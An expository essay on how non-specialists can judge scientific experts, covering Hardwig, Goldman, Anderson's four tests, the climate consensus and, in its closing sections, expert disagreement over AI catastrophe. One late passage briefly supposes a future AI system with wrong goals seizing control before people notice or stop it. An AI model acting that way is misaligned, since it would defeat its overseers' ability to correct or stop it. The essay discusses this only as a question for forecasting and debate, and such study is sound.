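# How non-specialists can judge the honesty and responsibility of scientific sources, from climate science to AI catastrophe

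## Judging the expert when you cannot judge the evidence

Most people who need an answer from science lack the training to weigh the evidence, so they take a scientist's word for it, and when scientists disagree, they have to choose which one to believe. This is a long-standing problem in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things through one another. Philosophers have proposed tests that non-specialists can apply to the scientist rather than to the evidence. Philosophers call anyone without training in the field in question a layperson or novice, even an expert in another field.

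Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, faced such a choice in 2000. According to IOL's *Scientists tread fine line ahead of summit*, he had come upon web pages by Peter Duesberg of the University of California, Berkeley. Duesberg belonged to a group that held that HIV does not always cause AIDS and that the drugs against it may do more harm than good. Mbeki put him on an advisory panel with leading mainstream AIDS researchers, including Luc Montagnier, a co-discoverer of the virus. The panel met in Pretoria that May and July. The first question in its brief, according to a government statement carried by Polity (2001), was what causes the immune deficiency that leads to death from AIDS. The Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel (2001) reported the following March, and the Indian magazine Frontline noted that it gave different sets of recommendations, depending on what members believed the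 cause to be.

HIV causes AIDS, and the evidence was already overwhelming in 2000. But Mbeki, an economist by training, could not have judged this from the virology, and Duesberg and Montagnier both had careers that usually indicate a scientist is worth listening to.

### Hardwig on epistemic dependence

Mbeki's reliance on experts, at least, was ordinary. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburetor rebuilt. A determined person could perhaps collect the evidence for any one such belief, but nobody could do it for all of them. Sometimes people lack the ability as well as the time. Hardwig, who struggled with freshman calculus, doubts ever being able to have the evidence for relativity physics.

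Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build, and the data took perhaps another 50 to collect. The teams then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If anybody knows the result, they know it partly by trusting the others.

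Hardwig considers a layperson B who has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe some claim p. Hardwig argues that these reasons make it rational for B to believe p, but are not evidence for p. Learning that A has the evidence does not strengthen the case for p, and a chain of people who each rely on the next has to end with somebody who has the evidence. Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A layperson may raise an objection, but must let the experts decide whether it is any good, even if it still seems good to the layperson.

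Hardwig offers little help in choosing which expert to rely on. Laypeople can spot the more obvious quacks, ask other experts, and refuse to defer to someone who is lying or has a stake in the outcome. But Hardwig grants that when experts disagree, laypeople have no method for deciding between them (unless somebody can rank the experts, and even the best will sometimes disagree). The rational course is then to suspend belief or, where that is impossible, to choose a belief on admittedly nonrational grounds. By 1991 Hardwig was describing trust in experts as "at least partially blind". In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) explains that this means people who trust the right expert do gain knowledge, but are lucky to have trusted well.

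### Goldman's reply

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argues that trust in an expert need not be blind. A person who lacks an expert's reasons may still have different reasons for thinking that the expert's are good, or better than a rival's. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with eyes closed while a speaker nearby describes the make and color of each passing vehicle. The listener has some reason to believe the speaker, but loses it on opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded, even without checking any of the descriptions. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, calls judgments of this kind second-order because people who make them decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe. Anderson turns these judgments into tests of expertise, honesty, epistemic responsibility and consensus.

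Goldman calls Mbeki's predicament the novice/2-expert problem. Two putative experts contradict each other, and the novice either has no opinions in their field or doesn't trust those opinions enough to judge the experts by them. A scientist judging a colleague can at least compare the colleague's views with their own. The novice also has no time to become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether someone in this position can be justified in trusting one expert more than the other.

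Much of an expert's argument consists of statements within the field whose truth a novice cannot check. Goldman calls these esoteric, and he calls the statements a novice can check exoteric. An esoteric statement can be easy to understand. A newspaper reader understands the sentence "this drug halved deaths in the trial" but cannot tell whether it is true, or how much it would prove about the drug if it were.

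Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice may still be able to use, one of which is how the experts perform in argument. Suppose one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never offers a rebuttal in return. The novice cannot tell whether any of the rebuttals is sound but can see that only one side is making them, and Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign of that side's superior expertise. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, because a well-coached witness has them too.

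A novice can also consider whether other experts agree. A novice who learns that two other laboratories ran their own experiments and reached the same result has more evidence to rely on. But a guru's disciples would also agree with the guru, so Goldman gives weight to the number of people who agree only to the extent that they reached their views with some independence.

The novice can also turn to "meta-experts", people able to judge the experts' expertise. Degrees and professional licenses are judgments of this kind. So is the advice a patient gets by asking several physicians in town about the local cardiologists, though Hardwig, who gives this example, remarks that the patient has only added a link to the chain of trust. A profession can also certify its members in skills the profession lacks. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who concluded that the real expertise of the mental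 health professions was very much in doubt despite their credentials. Credentials would not have helped Mbeki much either, since there was a Berkeley professor on one side and a discoverer of the virus on the other.

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests and biases with a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Unfavorable conclusions appeared in 38% of the analyses with nonprofit sponsors, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap alone does not show how much distortion there was, since a company may prefer to sponsor analyses of drugs it already expects to do well. Still, readers can often find out who paid for an analysis, while most facts about an expert are harder to learn. Goldman regards a bias that runs through an entire field as the more serious problem. If researchers who compete for funds habitually overstate their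 evidence to outsiders, their colleagues' agreement and the meta-experts' appraisals share the same bias, which a novice will have difficulty detecting.

Goldman thinks past track record may be the best of the five sources. Novices can use it because a statement is esoteric only relative to a person's position, including their position in time, so a statement they cannot check now may become one they can check later. A prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130 is esoteric today, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to check it by looking up. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have a way of knowing that other people lack, since luck is a poor explanation when there were thousands of possible answers. Car owners judge mechanics by their records in the same way, without understanding engines. Once novices have verified a few experts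 like this, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or vouch for. However, novices need access to the record, which a juror listening to two expert witnesses usually does not have.

Hardwig still has defenders. In *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Miller and Freiman summarize Miller's 2015 argument, which starts from the fact that scientists often announce discoveries on defective evidence and that their listeners cannot tell these cases from sound ones. Listeners have the same evidence about the speaker in both cases but gain knowledge only in the sound one, so Miller concludes that their justification must depend partly on other people. Goldman could accept most of this. His novice/2-expert problem is about whether a novice can have better grounds for trusting one expert than another, and a novice can have better grounds even when the trusted expert's evidence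 turns out to be defective.

### What makes a marker informative

The five sources give the novice markers, which are observable features of a scientist or of a scientist's conduct that someone might take as signs of reliability or unreliability. A marker is useful only if it is more common among reliable scientists than unreliable ones, or the reverse. If reliable scientists lose their tempers with critics as often as unreliable ones do, a novice learns nothing about reliability from a lost temper, even if it looks bad.

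Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief on new evidence, makes this exact. Write P(marker | reliable) for the share of reliable sources that show the marker, and P(marker | unreliable) for the share of unreliable ones that do. Then:

posterior odds that a source is reliable = prior odds × P(marker | reliable) / P(marker | unreliable)

The prior odds are the novice's odds before noticing the marker, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Goldman uses a ratio of the same form to work out how much a second expert's agreement should add to the first expert's opinion.

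Suppose that 10% of reliable sources and 60% of unreliable sources show a certain fault. The likelihood ratio is 10/60, or 1/6. A novice who gave a source even odds of being reliable should, after seeing the fault, lower them to 1 to 6, a probability of one in seven, or about 14%. Counting gives the same answer, since among 100 reliable and 100 unreliable sources, 70 would show the fault, and 10 of those 70 would be reliable.

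How much the fault should lower a novice's trust depends on the starting odds and on how common the fault is among reliable sources. A novice who starts at 9 to 1 in the source's favor, perhaps because of its long record of success, drops to 9 to 6 and should still think the source 60% likely to be reliable. If half of the reliable sources also had the fault, the ratio would be 5/6, and finding the fault would lower a 50% probability only to about 45%. Not finding the fault is also evidence, because 90% of reliable sources and 40% of unreliable ones are free of it, so a clean search raises a 50% probability to about 69%. Finding two faults of this strength would lower even odds to 1 to 36, but only if the faults occur independently within each group. If one always accompanies the other, finding the second adds nothing, and the probability that the source is reliable stays at 14%.

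Getting the two percentages is much harder than doing the arithmetic. Somebody must first sort the reliable sources from the unreliable to find out how often the unreliable ones show a fault, and for most markers nobody has. Friedberg and colleagues sorted analyses by who paid for them, not by whether they were right. The novice mostly has to guess, and Levy argues that guessing well takes expertise the novice lacks. But even guessing makes the novice consider how often a reliable scientist would have done the same, which people tend not to ask when they catch a scientist in some fault.

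A claim can also be probably true even when its source is probably unreliable. When the listener in the parked car discovers the blindfold, they should stop relying on the speaker's word that the last car was red, but they should not conclude that it was some other color. Discrediting a source removes the support that its word gave the claim and puts the novice back where they stood without it. The discovery would count against the claim only if the source were wrong more often than chance, and few people are. This is easy to miss with two rival experts, because when one is discredited the novice rightly moves towards the other. The novice moves because the second expert's testimony is now unopposed, and that testimony is worth only as much as the expert's own reliability.

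Nearly all of Goldman's sources of evidence are hard to apply to AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm caused by advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the fear, so non-specialists cannot choose between them by credentials or the esteem of colleagues. Track records help less than usual because the event lies in the future. Anyone can check an eclipse forecast on the day, but nobody would be left to check a correct forecast of extinction. A good record on nearer questions, such as what next year's systems will be able to do, concerns a different subject. The companies that build the systems hold much of the evidence, including internal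 test results and unreleased models. Outside experts often cannot examine it, and many of the experts who can work for those companies.

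## Anderson's four tests of a scientific source

Goldman asks whether a single novice can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another. Anderson asks the same about a whole electorate. Critics of democracy have long complained that ordinary citizens are not competent to do the thinking that democracy requires of them, and Anderson concedes that the complaint may have some force where a policy depends on technical science. The reply has six steps:

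1. Policy on technical matters is responsible only if it rests on scientific research.
2. Policy in a democracy is legitimate only if citizens are able to judge the case for it.
3. Citizens without scientific training cannot judge the research.
4. Citizens who take other people's word for something are still judging the case, provided they can tell whose word to trust.
5. Citizens can tell which scientists to trust, and whether those scientists agree.
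6. So a policy can rest on research that citizens cannot judge and still be legitimate.

If the argument stopped at step 3, a democracy would have to choose between ignoring science and governing without its citizens' judgment. Step 4 is about testimony in general. People rely on one another's word for much of what they believe, as in Hardwig's list, and Anderson sees no reason this should disqualify them from governing themselves. Step 5 needs the most defense, which the four tests are meant to provide.

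Step 4 is open to doubt because a policy depends on values as well as facts. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, distinguishes believing what experts report from doing what they recommend. A patient may believe everything a doctor says about a tumor and still refuse the recommended treatment because the doctor has not understood what matters most to the patient. Similarly, a citizen may accept what climate scientists say about warming and reject a carbon tax that some of them favor. Anderson agrees that scientists have no special expertise in value judgments, so the argument is safest if it covers only the factual part of the case for a policy.

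Anderson designs the tests for someone with a high school education who can navigate the web and has access only to scholarly work posted there.

### Competence, sincerity and answerability

The tests of expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility assess what Bennett calls competence, sincerity and responsibility. Competent scientists have access to the evidence and the skill to evaluate it. Sincere scientists say what they believe and don't mislead people by reporting only some of their beliefs or leaving out an explanation that listeners need. Responsible scientists answer to other inquirers by responding to the evidence and arguments they raise against the scientists' claims.

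Answerability is the least familiar of the three. Aristotle thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will, and psychologists who study credibility have mostly used similar lists, according to *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*. Those lists describe the speaker and the speaker's attitude towards the audience. Anderson adds a quality that shows in how scientists treat one another. A layperson cannot tell whether a scientist ran an experiment properly, but other scientists often can, so the layperson looks at whether the scientist takes their objections into account.

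Anderson describes two ways to fail. Dogmatists persist in a claim while ignoring other experts' objections, which leaves outsiders no reason to think the claim rests on a rational assessment of the evidence. Arrogant scientists expect others to take their word for something they refuse to justify to their peers, and so claim an authority they have not earned.

Suppose a toxicologist has studied fish for thirty years, takes no money from industry and sincerely believes that a certain pesticide is harmless to trout at ten micrograms per liter. Two other laboratories then publish experiments in which trout die at half that concentration. She never replies, and for five years she keeps giving reporters and town councils the same safe limit. She is competent and sincere but not answerable. She may be right, since the other laboratories could have made a mistake. But a resident who wants to know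 whether the river is safe cannot tell whether she has found a mistake or is ignoring the experiments. If she had replied that the laboratories had too little oxygen in their tanks, the resident could not have judged the reply but would have known that she had responded to the evidence.

### Expertise

The expertise test looks for facts about training, publication and recognition. Anderson arranges them as a ladder, from the lowest level of expertise to the highest:

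1. laypeople;
2. people with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in an applied science far from the field in question;
3. scientists with a doctorate in another field;
4. scientists with a doctorate in another field who have a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the field's use of statistics;
5. scientists with a doctorate in the field;
6. scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field;
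7. scientists whose current findings other experts in the field recognize and build on;
8. leaders of the field, who have advanced theories that won general acceptance, opened up major lines of research or developed methods that became standard.

A person's word should count for more the higher their rung, and the increase is especially steep over the top three rungs. In a highly technical subject such as climate science, people on the second and third rungs have little expertise. Anderson lets them speak but gives their views little weight, however eminent they are in other fields. A physicist with a Nobel Prize for work on lasers would be on the third rung in climate science, well below an obscure researcher who publishes regularly on clouds.

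Most of this takes a few minutes to check. A university web page usually gives a scientist's degrees and department. Google Scholar, a free search engine for academic work, lists the scientist's papers and how often other papers cite them. The titles usually show whether the papers are about the climate. For the top two rungs, Anderson suggests looking at major grants, the standing of the journals, offices held in professional societies, membership of bodies such as the US National Academy of Sciences, and prizes.

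Nearly all of these are marks of approval from other scientists. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, objects that Anderson's criteria are largely of this kind, and so will not persuade someone who thinks scientific institutions favor researchers who affirm climate change. The objection is strongest against the ladder and weaker against the tests of honesty and responsibility, which mainly concern what scientists have done.

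### Honesty

Anderson lists four things that cast doubt on a scientist's honesty:

- conflicts of interest, such as money from someone who has a stake in getting people to believe the claim;
- past scientific dishonesty, including plagiarism, faked experiments or data, and repeatedly citing research that does not support one's claims;
- misleading statements, such as cherry-picked data, other misuse of statistics, or quotations out of context;
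- persistently misrepresenting what opponents claim and argue, or falsely accusing them of dishonesty.

A layperson can look for a conflict of interest in the funding statement that many journals print with a paper, or on the "about" page of the organization that published a report. The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees investigations into federally funded health research, posts its misconduct findings online, but its *Case Summaries* page lists only people currently under sanction. The Retraction Watch Database records papers that journals have withdrawn, and users can look up an author's retractions there, according to a guide from HSLS, the University of Pittsburgh's health sciences library. A retraction is weaker evidence of misconduct than an ORI finding because journals also withdraw papers over honest mistakes.

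Misleading statements are harder to catch. Noticing that a graph starts in an unusually hot year takes some knowledge of the data, whereas anyone can look up a quotation and read the sentences around it, or compare a scientist's account of an opponent's view with what the opponent wrote. Anderson accepts that laypeople will miss some dishonesty, and claims only that they can recognize it when the evidence is on the web and takes no special knowledge to verify.

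### Epistemic responsibility

The responsibility test is whether a scientist has avoided answering to other experts. In peer review, other experts examine a paper before a journal accepts it. Anderson says scientists evade this system if they refuse without good reason to share their data, do not describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the experiment, do not submit their research to peer-reviewed journals, or take their ideas to the press or politicians before making the case to experts. A layperson can search for the paper behind a newspaper story and compare the dates to see which came first. Many papers also state where readers can get the data.

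Dialogic irrationality is Anderson's term for repeating a claim that others have publicly refuted without responding to the refutation. Anderson's example is an evolution denialist who hears about a series of whale fossils and then repeats that no transitional fossils exist. To check for it, a layperson has to find the claim, the refutation and whatever the scientist said afterwards. The marker does not apply if nobody can show that the two sides ever engaged with each other.

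The remaining two markers are promoting a crackpot theory on some other subject and voluntarily associating with crackpots, for instance by publishing their work or publishing in their venues. Anderson counts only theories that the public generally knows to be baseless, since laypeople can't be expected to recognize every theory that scientists reject. The example is the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, which now counts against anyone who holds it when they speak on another subject. It could not help Mbeki, because the cause of AIDS was the question he faced. These two markers are less direct than the others because they show only that a scientist's judgment has failed elsewhere or that the scientist associates with crackpots, not how the scientist has treated critics on the subject at hand.

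The lists for honesty and responsibility contain only marks against a scientist. Someone who has never attracted public attention passes both, because a layperson will find nothing recorded against them. Anderson also gives no likelihood ratios for the markers.

### Consensus

The fourth test applies to a field rather than to a single scientist. Anderson regards disagreement at the cutting edge of science as normal and useful, because researchers with different methods and evidence explore more hypotheses and catch one another's biases. Like Hardwig, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment while the disagreement lasts. Once the vast majority of a diverse group of inquirers agrees, laypeople should accept the conclusion, even if a few scientists dissent and a few of those who agree have made errors or behaved dishonestly. The agreement has to be among trustworthy experts, so this test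 depends on the other three.

Laypeople can learn of a scientific consensus from three kinds of sources, without counting experts' opinions themselves. Reviews of the published literature show what most work in the field states or takes for granted. Surveys collect experts' views directly, and laypeople should consider whether the questions favored one answer, whether the sample was representative and whether the researchers took care to include only trustworthy experts. Leading scientists also issue joint reports, often through national academies.

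### The demonstration on global warming

Anderson applied the tests to the theory of global warming. The theory holds that the earth has warmed in recent decades, that greenhouse gases and changes in land use are the main causes, that human activity is largely responsible for both, and that warming will continue unless people limit greenhouse gas emissions. Anderson used only what appeared in the first few results of a simple Google search or in prominent links from them. In April 2010 the top stable result for "global warming" was the Wikipedia article, which linked to others on scientific opinion, the controversy and climate change denial.

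All three kinds of evidence pointed to a consensus. The 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, put the chance that human activity had caused most of the warming at 90% or more. Thirty-two national science academies endorsed the theory, and no scientific body of national or international standing rejected it. Of 928 journal abstracts published between 1993 and 2003, 75% accepted human-caused warming, explicitly or implicitly, and none rejected it. The other 25% dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

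Anderson also used two studies of the experts themselves. The first was a 2009 survey of earth scientists, which invited 10,257 people and got 3,146 replies. It asked whether human activity was a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures:

| Group | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists | 47% |
| Meteorologists | 64% |
| All respondents | 82% |
| Climate scientists who publish mostly on climate change | 97% |

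The second study, from 2010, covered researchers who had each published at least 20 articles in climate science. Of these, 97% to 98% supported the theory. The unconvinced researchers had published about half as many papers as the convinced, and other scientists cited them far less often.

The 97% in the 2009 survey is less solid than its fame suggests, because it represents 75 people out of 77. Fewer than a third of the invited scientists replied. The question was also weaker than the theory, because someone can think human activity is a significant factor without thinking it is the main one. The count of abstracts does not depend on who answers a questionnaire, but papers on the effects of climate change were counted as implicitly accepting the human cause. These weaknesses are different, and they are unlikely to have all produced nearly the same answer by accident.

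Later work has strengthened the result. *Consensus revisited* (Myers, Doran and colleagues, 2021) repeated the survey and asked whether the earth was warming mostly because of human activity, which is much closer to what the theory claims. It also counted respondents' publications instead of relying on their own account of their expertise. Of 153 climate experts confirmed in this way, 98.7% agreed, as did all of those with 20 or more climate papers in the previous five years. The response rate was about 25%, lower than in 2009. LSU's *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved* reports that agreement had risen to 84% among economic geologists and 91% among meteorologists. *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (Lynas, Houlton and Perry, 2021) put agreement in the literature at over 99%. The IPCC's wording has also become stronger,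 from "very likely" in 2007 to "extremely likely" in 2013 and "unequivocal" in 2021, as Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* recounts.

The dissenters did badly on expertise. In 2008, the organizers of their best-known list, the Oregon Petition, claimed 31,072 signers, of whom 3,697 said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences and only 1,400 said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* randomly sampled 30 of the signers who claimed climate doctorates, it found one active researcher and six people who would no longer sign. The petition had circulated with a report laid out to look like an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a fake volume number, which counts against the organizers' honesty. Another list, from the minority staff of a US Senate committee,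 named more than 700 dissenting scientists. According to a blog that Anderson reached through Wikipedia, many of them were not scientists, and many others accepted the theory and had protested in vain against being listed.

A later study, *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, found a similar gap in expertise. Only 224 of 386 prominent contrarians had even one article in its database of research publications. Those 224 had published 3,367 articles between them, compared with 12,665 for the 224 most-cited climate scientists. Using only the most-cited climate scientists exaggerates the difference.

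On responsibility, Anderson found that scientists who accept the theory investigate accusations of error and correct any errors they find. The dissenters mostly took their case to the press rather than to journals, and they kept repeating accusations after others had answered them, as in the dispute over a reconstruction of temperatures over the past thousand years. Journals might have been rejecting sound papers by dissenters, which would make the dissenters' absence from the literature look worse than it was. Anderson replies that if dissenters had a substantial body of unfairly rejected work, they would have published it with the referees' comments, and they had not.

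Anderson does not apply every test to both sides in the demonstration. Anderson notes that some of the dissenters on the Senate list had oil-industry funding, and that a think tank that promotes business interests funded the third site in the Google results, but does not look into the funding of mainstream climate scientists. On the ladder, major grants even count in their favor. There is a reason to treat the two kinds of funding differently if a public grant agency has no stake in the answer and an oil company does, but a reader who suspects the agency would want an argument for that.

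Anderson concludes that laypeople can easily make these judgments about global warming, but that is one unusually well-documented case. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that a similar search on supply-side economics turns up confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus. Anderson answers that economists do agree that tax cuts at current US rates do not pay for themselves, and that knowledgeable citizens have failed to make this easy to find. But a layperson who searched in the meantime would not have learned of this agreement, so step 5 holds only where someone has already made the consensus easy to find.

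People who can make this judgment don't always make it. A 2010 Gallup poll that Anderson cites found that only half of Americans believed most scientists think global warming is occurring, down from 65% in 2006. Anderson blames misleading media reports, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to trust experts whose claims suit one's values. Sixteen years after the Gallup poll, the figure was still only 58% in a Yale and George Mason University poll, and another 20% thought there was a lot of disagreement among scientists, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026).

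## Recognising expertise where outsiders cannot check success

Most of the facts on Anderson's ladder are marks of approval from other scientists, so the ladder helps an outsider only if the field itself deserves trust. Astrologers could award one another degrees and prizes without being able to predict anyone's future. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks how outsiders can tell whether a field deserves trust, and what happens when they cannot.

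### Obvious domains, subtle domains and islands

Nguyen calls a domain obvious if it produces results whose success an ordinary adult can see. In axe-throwing, anyone can test a self-described expert by handing over an axe and pointing at a distant target. Outsiders judge an aeronautical engineer less directly. They may barely understand what the engineer says about wings, but they can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. That success belongs to the whole discipline, so it gives them a reason to trust its standards, and therefore to take an engineer's license and peer-reviewed papers seriously. Obviousness comes in degrees. Accounting is less obvious than axe-throwing because checking an accountant's work takes some algebra.

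A domain is subtle if outsiders have no such test. Nguyen's candidates include number theory, abstract expressionist painting and particle physics. To someone without training, a good proof in number theory looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. But outsiders can still have reason to trust a subtle domain if an obvious one depends on it. Anyone can see that reactors and bombs work, so outsiders can trust nuclear engineers, and they can trust particle physicists because the engineers rely on their results. The philosopher Philip Kitcher named this indirect calibration. Once outsiders trust physics as a field, they can also learn something from physicists' degrees and prizes.

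A cognitive island is a domain that is subtle and has no link to any obvious domain. Only people who already have expertise in it can tell who else does. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely islands and that philosophy may be one. Other domains come close, such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash. It had tests, but they were so obscure that for a time outsiders could hardly use them, and Nguyen suggests calling such a domain a cognitive swamp. The crash was a test that anyone could understand, but it came too late to help anyone choose an adviser.

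### Using experts on an island

The philosopher Michael Cholbi has argued that moral experts are no use to anyone. Recognizing good moral advice takes moral expertise, so the only people who can identify a moral expert are those who don't need one. If the argument worked, it would apply to every field where outsiders cannot check success. Nguyen replies that Cholbi divides people into complete novices and experts who never need help, when nearly everyone is somewhere in between. Trained musicians, for example, ask one another which albums to buy. Someone who must decide quickly what to do about a plagiarizing student may ask a friend who can reach in moments the same moral conclusions that would take them a month. They may trust another friend on racial sensitivity, where they know their own judgment is poor, because that friend has shown good judgment wherever they could check it.

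Noticing how they came to agree with an adviser can help people judge whether the adviser knows more than they do. If they rated advisers purely by agreement, they could never find one better than themselves. But if an adviser keeps producing arguments that a student hadn't thought of and that turn out on reflection to be better, the student has reason to think the adviser knows more.

None of this helps a complete novice, for whom Nguyen accepts Cholbi's conclusion. It doesn't help opponents settle a dispute either. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who is an economist but disagree on which economists are best, so they cannot agree on a referee.

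Choosing experts in this way can also take a careful person further from the truth. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can occur when people rely on other experts to check their beliefs, choose those experts using their own beliefs and abilities, and have no independent way to discover a failure. Suppose a woman starts with a mistaken moral outlook. She finds advisers who share the mistake perceptive and the others obtuse. The advisers she chooses confirm her outlook, so she applies it more confidently when she chooses the next one. She may be honest, hardworking and willing to listen throughout. Nobody has to behave badly for this to happen, whereas other accounts of echo chambers usually blame somebody, such as broadcasters who teach their listeners to distrust all other media.

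Listening to everyone equally may not solve this problem. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, by Nguyen's account, it promoted true beliefs only on the assumption that more confident people are more often right. Without that assumption, it promoted whichever beliefs were most deeply entrenched.

### When everyone can see the track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has. The usual worry is that novices can't see or understand it. In *Track Records*, Huang uses a computer model to show that track records can mislead even people who see them perfectly. The agents in the model are scientists who judge one another, and none is a complete novice, but the result matters to novices because they often rely on what scientists think of one another.

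Each scientist in the model tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possible answers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In every round each scientist tosses the coin once and updates by Bayes' rule, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. The scientist then mixes the result with the opinions of the colleagues who have the best records:

new belief = c × belief from own evidence + (1 − c) × average belief of chosen colleagues

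Each scientist has their own random weight c between 0 and 1. The most selective scientists consult only the top 5% of the community, and the least selective consult the top half.

A scientist's track record is the average score of all their predictions so far. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.3 scores 1 − (0.3 − 0)² = 0.91 if the coin lands tails, and 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51 if it lands heads. Everyone can see everyone else's correctly calculated record.

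Huang compared this community with one whose members also ranked one another by track record but based their beliefs only on their own tosses. Over 600 runs of 100 rounds each, the scientists who listened to the best performers were less accurate on the whole. How highly they rated one another was also a much worse guide to who was accurate, so a novice who trusted the most respected scientist would have done worse in their community.

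Early luck explains both results. After a few tosses, some scientists have the best records by chance. Others adopt their opinions, and soon almost all of them hold similar opinions. Longer records don't correct this because the scientists' opinions are now too similar for their scores to differ much. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a scientist who expects 70% outscores one who expects 72% by an average of only 0.0004 per toss, and it would take thousands of tosses for the difference to show.

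Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone, and less when half of them chose their informants at random. Real scientists may have too few predictions to wait for, and each has a good reason to consult the best performers and leave random choice to others. Huang notes that a similar model by Justin Bruner and Bennett Holman gave a more hopeful result, partly because its scientists were slow to change whom they consulted. So the danger is greatest when people quickly choose whom to consult on the basis of short track records.

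### Who is an expert on AI catastrophe?

To place anyone on Anderson's ladder, a layperson must first decide which field the question belongs to. Four groups claim a hearing on AI catastrophe. Machine learning researchers build systems that learn from data. Safety researchers study how to keep such systems from doing what nobody intended. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records at predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Some philosophers have worked on how very capable artificial agents would behave. Their places depend heavily on the choice of field:

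| Group | If the field is machine learning | If the field is AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | Upper rungs, with Hinton, Bengio and LeCun at the top | Experts in a neighboring field, unless they also study risk |
| Safety researchers | Upper rungs, if they publish regularly in machine learning | Upper rungs |
| Superforecasters | Near the bottom, or outsiders with a relevant skill | The same |
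| Philosophers | Doctorates in another field, some with a relevant skill | Some near the top, such as Nick Bostrom, whose work opened up lines of research |

Superforecasters score poorly on the ladder because it rewards doctorates and publications, and they have instead the kind of evidence that Goldman rates most highly. The idea of superforecasters came partly from doubt about credentials. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed highly credentialed analysts disagreeing fundamentally about the Cold War, and wondered what "expert" could then mean.

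Treating AI risk as a field of its own also has a drawback. People often enter it because they already think the risk is serious, so their agreement partly reflects who chose to join. There may also be no experts on the question. Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, defines an expert as someone who has more evidence about a domain than most people, reasons better from it, and is sufficiently competent as a result. The last condition excludes the phrenologist Franz Gall, however much he knew about skulls, because nobody can competently judge personality from the shape of a skull. Many people have spent longer studying AI catastrophe than the public has, but none can yet point to a success that would show they are sufficiently competent.

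Whichever field the layperson chooses, its leaders disagree. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would transform society gradually and that catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals was a speculative risk. That October, Hinton and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

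Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ widely. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, regularly surveys LEAP, a panel of 339 experts described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause more than 10% of the world's people to die within a five-year period. The median expert gave 10% if AI progress up to 2030 was rapid and 2% if it was slow. In an earlier study, the institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant domains, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

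Some of these people may be speaking outside their competence. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the term for experts who judge questions in another field where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, did this when he promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. Levy accuses novices who judge experts of something similar. On AI catastrophe, a machine learning researcher can call philosophers trespassers, and a safety researcher can reply that skill at training neural networks doesn't make anyone an expert on how a system smarter than people would behave.

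Both accusations rest on the assumption that the question belongs to one field. Ballantyne also discusses questions that require evidence and skills from several fields. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is such a question. Whether a future system would seize control depends on what goals its training gives it (machine learning), what a capable agent would do to achieve those goals (philosophy and decision theory), and whether people would notice in time and be able to stop it (computer security and politics). Nobody is an expert in all of these fields, so anyone who gives a single probability of catastrophe is trespassing in at least one. A novice can give an expert more weight on some parts of the question than on others. Hinton's opinion of how neural networks learn, for example, deserves more weight than his opinion of how governments will react.

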